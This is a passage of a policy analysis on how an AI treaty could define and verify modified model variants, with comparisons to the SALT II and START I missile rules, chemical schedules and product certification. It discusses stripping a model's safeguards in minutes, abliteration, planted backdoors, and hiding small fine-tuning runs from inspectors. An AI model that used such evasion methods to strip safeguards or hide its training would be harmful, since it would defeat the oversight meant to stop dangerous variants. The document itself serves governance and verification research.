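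A planted fingerprint is technically a harmless backdoor. A treaty that required declarations of hidden triggers would need an exception for it, and governments might dislike running a model with a secret trigger planted by a foreign company. A state that meant to cheat would also have no reason to plant one in its own parent model. The method therefore best suits developers that publish their weights and want to trace what others do with them.

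### How long an inspector would have

Lineage tests help only once inspectors have found a variant, and inspectors are unlikely to catch a small one while it is being made. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100 chips run at roughly 1.6×10^16 FLOP a second. At that speed, the hypothetical variants take minutes or hours to make. The last column of the table is based on inspectors looking at the cluster once every seven days, at a time the maker doesn't know, and recognising the run if they see it.

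| Run | FLOP | Time on 16 chips | Time on one chip | Chance of detection on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored variant | 6×10^18 | 6 minutes | 1.7 hours | 1 in 1,600 |
| Safeguard-stripped variant | 1.2×10^19 | 13 minutes | 3.4 hours | 1 in 800 |
| Uplift-tuned variant | 1.2×10^21 | 21 hours | 14 days | 1 in 8 |
| Smallest run that needs a report in the draft treaty | 10^22 | 7.3 days | 117 days | Certain |

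Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate in a fast, low-precision format (FP8) and reach half their maximum speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The table also leaves out memory limits. A model with 200 billion parameters would fit on 16 chips only if the modifier used a memory-saving method, such as training a small add-on, and it wouldn't fit on one chip without heavy compression. If the chips ran at a quarter of the assumed speed, the uplift-tuned variant would take three and a half days and the stripped variant would take 50 minutes, so inspectors would still almost always miss it.

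Inspectors would also have to know the cluster existed. The draft treaty requires declared, monitored facilities only for clusters larger than 16 H100s, so all three variants could come from hardware outside the system. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight chips, but that would only double the times. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find and clusters below 100 to be quite difficult.

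A small run is no easier to detect in a large declared facility. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could do all the computation for the stripped variant in about an eighth of a second, and for the uplift-tuned one in 12 seconds. If inspectors could account for 99% of the facility's work on a given day, the other 1% would be enough for about 70 uplift-tuned variants.

Inspectors might do better by monitoring what the chips are being used for. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to distinguish training a model from running one, and even six minutes of fine-tuning is training. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that could resist secret tampering by a capable state. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access. This kind of monitoring also wouldn't detect abliteration, which removes a model's refusals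 without training. A small illegitimate training job could also be hidden inside a legitimate one.

### What each rule would require of inspectors

The four rules depend on different evidence.

| Rule | Training records | Access to weights | Behavioural tests | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family rule | Needed if the clearance limits later training | Needed to confirm descent | Needed for the parent | Useful if a party rigs the first assessment |
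| Compute threshold | Essential | Can identify the parent but not the amount of training | Little use | Useful for hidden runs |
| Behaviour or risk | Little use | Needed to confirm that the tested model is the one in use | Essential for parent and variant | Useful if a party hides a variant |
| Hazard trigger | Essential for the data and purpose | Can show that someone altered the model | Can reveal lost refusals or new skills | May be the only evidence of a planted trigger |

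Inspectors have the least to do under the family rule, since they can concentrate on the parent. They still have to stop a party from passing off a separate model as a variant of one that the assessors have already cleared. Weight tests suit this task well, because they will show no relationship between the parent and a model trained from a new random start, and the party can't easily fake one without using the parent's weights.

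Inspectors can't tell from a finished model file how much training went into it, so enforcing a compute threshold depends on records and on monitoring the chips. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, Scher and colleagues' draft would let the treaty body ask for copies of the model from different stages of training, including the final one. Inspectors could compare these with the declared parent and would notice if a laboratory had started from a different model. Below the threshold, parties would not have to provide anything.

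The behavioural rule is easier to check once inspectors have the variant, because they can repeat the tests themselves. A dishonest laboratory could submit a harmless variant and run another one in private, so the inspectors would have to compare the submitted variant's hash with those of the models running on site. They could do that at a declared facility but not in a building they don't know about.

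A hazard trigger is the hardest rule to verify in full. Tests can show that a model no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the training data can show that a laboratory meant to improve the model's knowledge of virology. But an inspector who finds only the model file may be unable to tell what its maker knew. The draft treaty provides for interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes and protections. These would help most with a large programme, which might employ virologists, engineers and administrators, and less with a graduate student who removes a model's safeguards alone in 13 minutes and has no colleagues to report it.

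Secrecy would limit tests on weights under any of the rules. The draft treaty bars inspectors from taking data out of a training facility, and few governments would let a rival copy a frontier model. A fingerprint is a possible compromise. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints are about 1.5 megabytes each, though they contain samples of the real weights. Because a party could submit a false fingerprint, Xu and Sheng outline a cryptographic proof that a fingerprint comes from a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights. They present it as a theoretical framework, so inspectors couldn't rely on it yet.

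### Whether a duty is worth having if it is hard to check

Supporters of a hazard trigger can reply that a duty to declare can be useful even if it is hard to verify. Breaches may come to light without an inspection if an employee talks, a hacker leaks the weights, or an intelligence service finds them. The other parties can then cite the missing declaration as grounds to demand an inspection or impose sanctions. Without the duty, the government responsible could say that it had broken no rule.

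Scher and colleagues' draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the other parties don't have to argue about intent. A party that discovers a training run above the limits, by whatever means, must report it and stop it.

The reply is strongest for long projects. Suppose a secret programme has a 10% chance of exposure each year. Over five years the chance is 41%, which may be enough to worry a government that values its reputation. The risk of exposure would do almost nothing to deter someone who works alone for an afternoon and keeps the result private.

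States have sometimes preferred to leave out of agreements what they couldn't check. The 1963 test ban didn't cover underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, as Scher and colleagues mention, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap them at 150 kilotons. A drafter could follow that example and require declarations only for variants large enough to detect. But a state that obeys an unverifiable ban on weapons tests gives up weapons development while its rival may not, which is usually a greater loss than the secrecy a state gives up by obeying an unverifiable duty to declare. The loss of secrecy is still unequal, because undeclared variants are probably more likely to be exposed in countries with a free press and legal protection for whistleblowers.

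A treaty that relied on later discovery would also need rules of evidence. Lineage tests can show which parent a variant came from, but not who altered it. If the parent's weights are public, a dangerous variant on a server in one country could be the work of the country's government, a criminal group or a foreign service trying to frame that government. The treaty should therefore require evidence beyond a lineage match, such as computing logs or testimony, before the parties hold a state responsible for making the variant.

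## How missile treaties and product approval treat modified versions

Governments have argued before about whether a modified product counts as a new one. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a numerical definition of a new missile. By 1983 they were disputing how to apply it, and in 1991 they replaced it. Aviation and medicines regulators routinely make similar decisions, but they can keep a product off the market, and no treaty body has comparable power over a state's weapons.

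### SALT II's 5% rule

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, usually called SALT II, in 1979. It capped the number of launchers and let each party flight-test and deploy only one new type of light intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Any other ICBM had to belong to a type that had been flight-tested by 1 May 1979.

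A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages from the existing types, or a different kind of propellant in any stage. It also counted as new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any aids for getting past missile defences.

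Suppose an old missile is 20 metres long and has a throw-weight of 600 kilograms. A version that is 20.8 metres long with a throw-weight of 620 kilograms is a modification, because the changes are 4% and 3.3%. A version with a throw-weight of 640 kilograms, an increase of 6.7%, is a new missile even if nothing else has changed.

The 5% figure depended on what changes each side could detect. According to a March 1984 analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, the Carter administration first wanted to ban all modifications, including changes to guidance systems. The US Defense Department, which was planning its own upgrades, objected, as did Moscow. Negotiators also realised that changes smaller than 5% would be hard to detect with aerial photography and remote monitoring.

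The definition left out accuracy, although a more accurate missile is a greater threat to targets such as underground silos. The Federation thought cheating on warhead weight would matter much less than the accuracy improvements the treaty allowed. An AI treaty that used a model's dimensions to decide whether it was new would have a worse gap. All three variants in the invented example have the same 200 billion parameters in the same arrangement as their parent, so none would count as new. To cover them, the treaty would have to list refusals and hazardous skills, which are harder to measure than a missile's diameter.

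SALT II also fixed a baseline for the one new missile type each party could build. A party could change the design during early flight tests. After the 25th launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, the missile's dimensions and weights had to stay within 5% of their values at that point. An AI treaty could similarly let a developer change a model freely during monitored development, then fix the baseline when assessors examine it.

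### Harmless members of a dangerous family

Elsewhere, SALT II used a family rule. If a party had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the party had also tested the type with a single warhead. The other side therefore didn't have to look inside each missile.

An aircraft built to a heavy bomber design counted as a heavy bomber unless it had visible differences, related to its function, showing that it couldn't do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to verify these differences with its own satellites and similar equipment. The Soviet Union therefore promised to alter 31 tankers built to a bomber design within six months of the treaty taking effect.

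The owner of the harmless version therefore had to show that it was harmless. It seems sensible to require the same of a developer who wants a treaty body to treat a variant as safer than its parent. But turning a tanker back into a bomber takes work in a hangar, whereas someone could strip the hypothetical parent model's safeguards in 13 minutes. A treaty should grant such exceptions only for changes that are hard to reverse, such as leaving dangerous biology out of the training data from the start, and even those changes need tests of how much fine-tuning it would take to undo them.

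### The argument over the SS-25

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile known in the West as the SS-24 and told the United States that this was the one new type it was allowed. On 8 February 1983 it tested another, the SS-25. When the United States asked about it, the Soviet Union replied that the missile was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, which it had deployed in the late 1960s. The SS-25 and SS-13 both had three stages and used solid fuel, so the dispute was about size and weight, mainly the difference in throw-weight, which the State Department recorded as the basis of the American objection.

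The United States lacked a reliable baseline. As the Federation explained, the United States had never obtained complete data on the launch-weight and throw-weight of the SS-13, which the Soviet Union had tested in the mid-1960s, when surveillance was less effective. Data on the SS-25 were also patchy. By March 1984 the missile had flown only four or five times, and the Soviet Union had encrypted much of the telemetry, the radio signals that a test missile sends about its performance. American ships near the impact area were reportedly out of action during at least one test. The Soviet Union said the United States had miscalculated the SS-13's throw-weight.

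*Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical paper on how the United States checked compliance, reports that American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were uncertain by around 10%. If the throw-weight of the hypothetical 600-kilogram missile were equally uncertain, an observer might estimate it at anywhere from 540 to 660 kilograms. A later version at 620 kilograms could appear as much as 15% heavier or 6% lighter. Either difference would make it a new type, although the true change is only 3.3%.

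The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about whether the SS-25 met a second rule. To stop a party from quickly adding warheads to a single-warhead missile, SALT II required the warhead to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight. American intelligence put the SS-25's share at 40% to 50%. The Soviet Union said it was above 50% and implied that it had flown a lighter package of instruments in place of the warhead.

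In 1984 the Reagan administration called the SS-25 a probable violation of the limit on new types. The Federation disagreed, because nobody had shown that the missile differed from the SS-13 by more than 5%. By October 1985, US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was calling it "an unquestionable violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*), and a Soviet spokesman was denying any breach (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*). The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, a presidential directive from December 1985, dropped the word "probable", cited evidence from nearly three years of tests, and counted the missile's deployment as a further violation.

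The US arms control agency estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's. For the true difference to be within 5%, the American figures would have had to be about 18% too low for the SS-13 and 18% too high for the SS-25. Errors that large in opposite directions seem unlikely, so the American case looks stronger, provided the agency calculated the 50% figure honestly. But the Soviet Union wouldn't disclose the specifications, so outsiders couldn't check.

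The two governments discussed the missile in the Standing Consultative Commission, their forum for such disputes, and through other diplomatic channels, but did not reach agreement. By June 1986, according to Weinberger, the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s. Reagan had by then announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits, and he cited Soviet non-compliance as a reason. The US Senate had never ratified the treaty. START I, the next treaty on these weapons, listed the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types, so the parties had no reason to keep arguing over whether the SS-25 had been new.

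### What the SS-25 dispute suggests for AI declarations

A treaty on AI models should establish the baseline before anyone has a reason to dispute it. If the parties kept sealed copies of each declared parent, as suggested earlier for behavioural tests, they could measure the parent again with modern methods, whereas the United States couldn't go back and observe the SS-13's test flights from the 1960s.

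SALT II also let a party choose which old missile to compare a new one with. The Federation thought the United States should have specified which missiles the Soviet Union could modernise, and suspected that Soviet negotiators had planned to use the SS-13 as a loophole. A developer with 20 declared models could likewise compare a new model with whichever one made it look least new. An AI treaty has an advantage here, because tests of model weights can often show which parent a variant came from. SALT II only compared measurements, so a missile designed from scratch could pass as a modification if its measurements were close enough.

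Secrecy also made it harder for the accuser to prove its case. SALT II allowed a party to encrypt telemetry unless this impeded verification. The Soviet Union offered to settle complaints about encryption if the United States would specify which channels it needed. According to the Federation, Washington reportedly declined. During the treaty negotiations, American officials had been reluctant to discuss telemetry in detail for fear of revealing what they could intercept. A government that discovered a rival's virology model by hacking into a laboratory would face the same problem. An AI treaty should therefore let a party request an inspection without revealing all its evidence, although the other side may then dismiss the request as speculative.

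### START I's definition

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991. The treaty required a missile to be compared with every type that a party had previously declared, and changed most of the thresholds.

| Characteristic | New type under SALT II | New type under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any difference | Any difference |
| Propellant | A change between liquid and solid in any stage | A different type in any stage |
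| Length | Difference of more than 5% | Difference of 10% or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | Difference of more than 5% at the widest point | Difference of 5% or more in the first stage |
| Launch-weight | Difference of more than 5% | Difference of 10% or more |
| Throw-weight | Difference of more than 5% | Increase of 21% or more, if the first stage's length also changes by 5% or more |

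The looser thresholds gave the parties more room for measurement error. The last row also ties throw-weight, which is hard to observe, to the length of the first stage, which is much easier to measure. A 50% increase in throw-weight would not have made a missile new unless its first stage had also changed in length or it met one of the other tests.

An AI treaty should treat a gain in hazardous skill as enough to require a new declaration, even without a visible change to the model. A missile that carries much more usually needs a bigger or different rocket, but a model can learn virology without any change in its number of parameters.

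START I also prevented parties from understating a new missile's throw-weight just by testing it with light payloads. They had to use the greatest throw-weight shown in flight tests, and the figure couldn't be lower than the calculated maximum that the missile could carry 11,000 kilometres. The equivalent for AI would be to record the best score that assessors can get from a variant, rather than its score when the developer limits its performance.

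The parties used a similar formula to count warheads. If a new type carried a single warhead, they took 40% of its throw-weight, divided that by the weight of its lightest warhead, and rounded down. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a 90-kilogram warhead, this gives 400 / 90, or about 4.4, so it counted as carrying at least four warheads. The parties counted what the missile could plausibly carry, much as assessors under the stronger family rule would judge a parent model by the worst variant they can make from it.

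The parties backed the definitions with shared data and inspections. They exchanged a database of their weapons and banned the encryption of telemetry, with limited exceptions. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, a commentary on START I, describes continuous monitoring at factories that made ICBMs for mobile launchers, where inspectors could check the containers and vehicles that left. At exhibitions, each party showed the features that distinguished certain weapons from similar ones. A party that wasn't satisfied could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission.

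These arrangements addressed the main weaknesses in the SS-25 dispute. The new commission still couldn't force a party to accept a ruling, but its members could argue from data that both sides had supplied. An AI treaty would need a similar exchange, but the parties would have to give up more secrecy. A rival can't build a missile from its length and weight, but a rival who obtains a model's weights has the finished product. The parties might exchange fingerprints and test results and keep the weights under seal.

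### Chemicals listed by family

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, settles many questions about new versions in advance because some entries in its schedules, which are lists of controlled chemicals, cover whole families. One entry describes a basic molecular structure and the range of groups that can be attached to it, with the nerve agents sarin and soman as examples. If a chemist makes a new member of that family, the schedule's rules already apply to it, and the parties don't have to decide whether it is a modified form of sarin.

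Another family is broad enough to include chemicals with ordinary industrial uses, and the drafters exempted one pesticide, fonofos, by name. An AI treaty could similarly cover every model whose weights come from a declared parent and exempt certain routine changes, such as approved forms of compression.

Any family definition can still leave something out. The schedules didn't include the Novichok nerve agents when one of them poisoned several people in England in 2018, and the entries the parties added for them took effect in 2020. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, though, because the convention's ban covers any toxic chemical unless someone has it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. The schedules mainly determine what the parties must declare and open to inspection. An AI treaty could ban models built for mass-casualty weapons whatever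 their origin, and use the family rule to decide who has to file a declaration. A laboratory that evaded the declaration by distilling a parent into a new model would still be breaking the treaty if it built the new model for such weapons.

The convention's exemption for small quantities would work less well for AI models. It lets laboratories make less than 100 grams a year in total of the most tightly controlled chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring it. A quantity limit makes sense for a substance that someone has to manufacture and store, but a laboratory with one copy of a dangerous model can make a thousand more in an afternoon.

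### Modified aircraft

In the United States and the EU, an aircraft design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets safety rules, before anyone can use it commercially. According to Williams and colleagues, regulators distinguish minor changes to a certified design, which don't appreciably affect its weight, balance, strength, reliability or similar characteristics, from major ones. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental type certificate, whether or not it built the original. To fit new fuel-saving wingtips, for instance, it must test and document their effect on performance and safety. The supplemental certificate covers the wingtips and their effect on the rest of the aircraft. For a very extensive change, such as a fundamental redesign of the flight-control software, regulators may require a new type certificate.

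The supplemental certificate gives drafters a middle option between letting a variant inherit its parent's clearance and treating it as a new model. Assessors could keep the parent's file and examine only what the modifier changed and how those changes affect the rest of the model. This would suit the uplift-tuned variant, because assessors could concentrate on its biology skills and refusals without retesting unrelated skills such as Danish.

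The regulator may look too narrowly at the change. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified in the United States as an amended version of a design from the 1960s. New flight-control software then contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A treaty body that examined only the listed changes could likewise miss a serious interaction between a modification and the original model.

### Altered medicines and traceable food

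In medicines law, the change control described earlier applies to a company that changes a drug it holds the licence for, but a company that copies another company's drug needs its own approval. In the United States, the copying company must show that its generic has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original.

Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream modifier could similarly have to show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original, or another agreed standard. This would work for the tax-letter model, whose maker could rerun the parent's tests and submit the results. It would also correctly stop the stripped variant, which fails the refusal tests. But the backdoored variant would pass. A laboratory can analyse a tablet's contents, but matching test scores don't show that two models will respond the same way to an input nobody has tried.

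EU food law requires businesses to be able to identify who supplied a food product to them and whom they supplied it to, which Williams and colleagues call "one step back – one step forward". If a supplier finds a contaminated ingredient, regulators can use businesses' records to find every product that contains it. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers of AI models could keep records of the original model and of their changes. If assessors then found a backdoor in the original model, they could trace the variants that might have inherited it. Suppliers must know their customers for this to work, so it would suit a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers but not weights that anyone can download anonymously.

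Product approval works partly because companies need the regulator's permission to sell. Airlines won't buy uncertified aircraft, and pharmacies won't stock unlicensed drugs. Commercial AI developers are in a similar position if governments can keep their products off the market. But a military laboratory has no customers to lose, and the government responsible for enforcing the treaty may have ordered the model itself. A national regulator can also settle a dispute over a commercial product, subject to the courts, while a treaty commission usually needs the agreement of the accused party.

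### Changes that nobody sees

The missile treaties depended on events that the other side could observe. A new missile had to fly repeatedly before its owner could rely on it, and each flight gave the other side a chance to measure it, so the Soviet Union couldn't have tested and deployed the SS-25 in secret. Even with such flights to observe, the United States needed about two years to estimate the size and throw-weight of another Soviet missile, the SS-19, with enough confidence to question Moscow about it, according to *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*. Someone who fine-tunes a model can test it in the same building, and inspectors would almost certainly miss a run as short as the 13 minutes the stripped variant took.

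The parties to an AI treaty could still apply an agreed definition of a new variant when a developer conducts a large training run, releases a model publicly or sells access to one, because these visible events give other governments something to examine. The definition would not help the parties discover a private variant, but if one came to light, it would help them decide whether its owner should have declared it.

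The treaties could also let each party see that the other had removed a weapon. Under SALT II, a weapon counted towards the limits until its owner dismantled it, destroyed it or removed it from the count in another agreed way. Deleting an illegal model variant wouldn't prove that it was gone, since the laboratory might have kept a copy.
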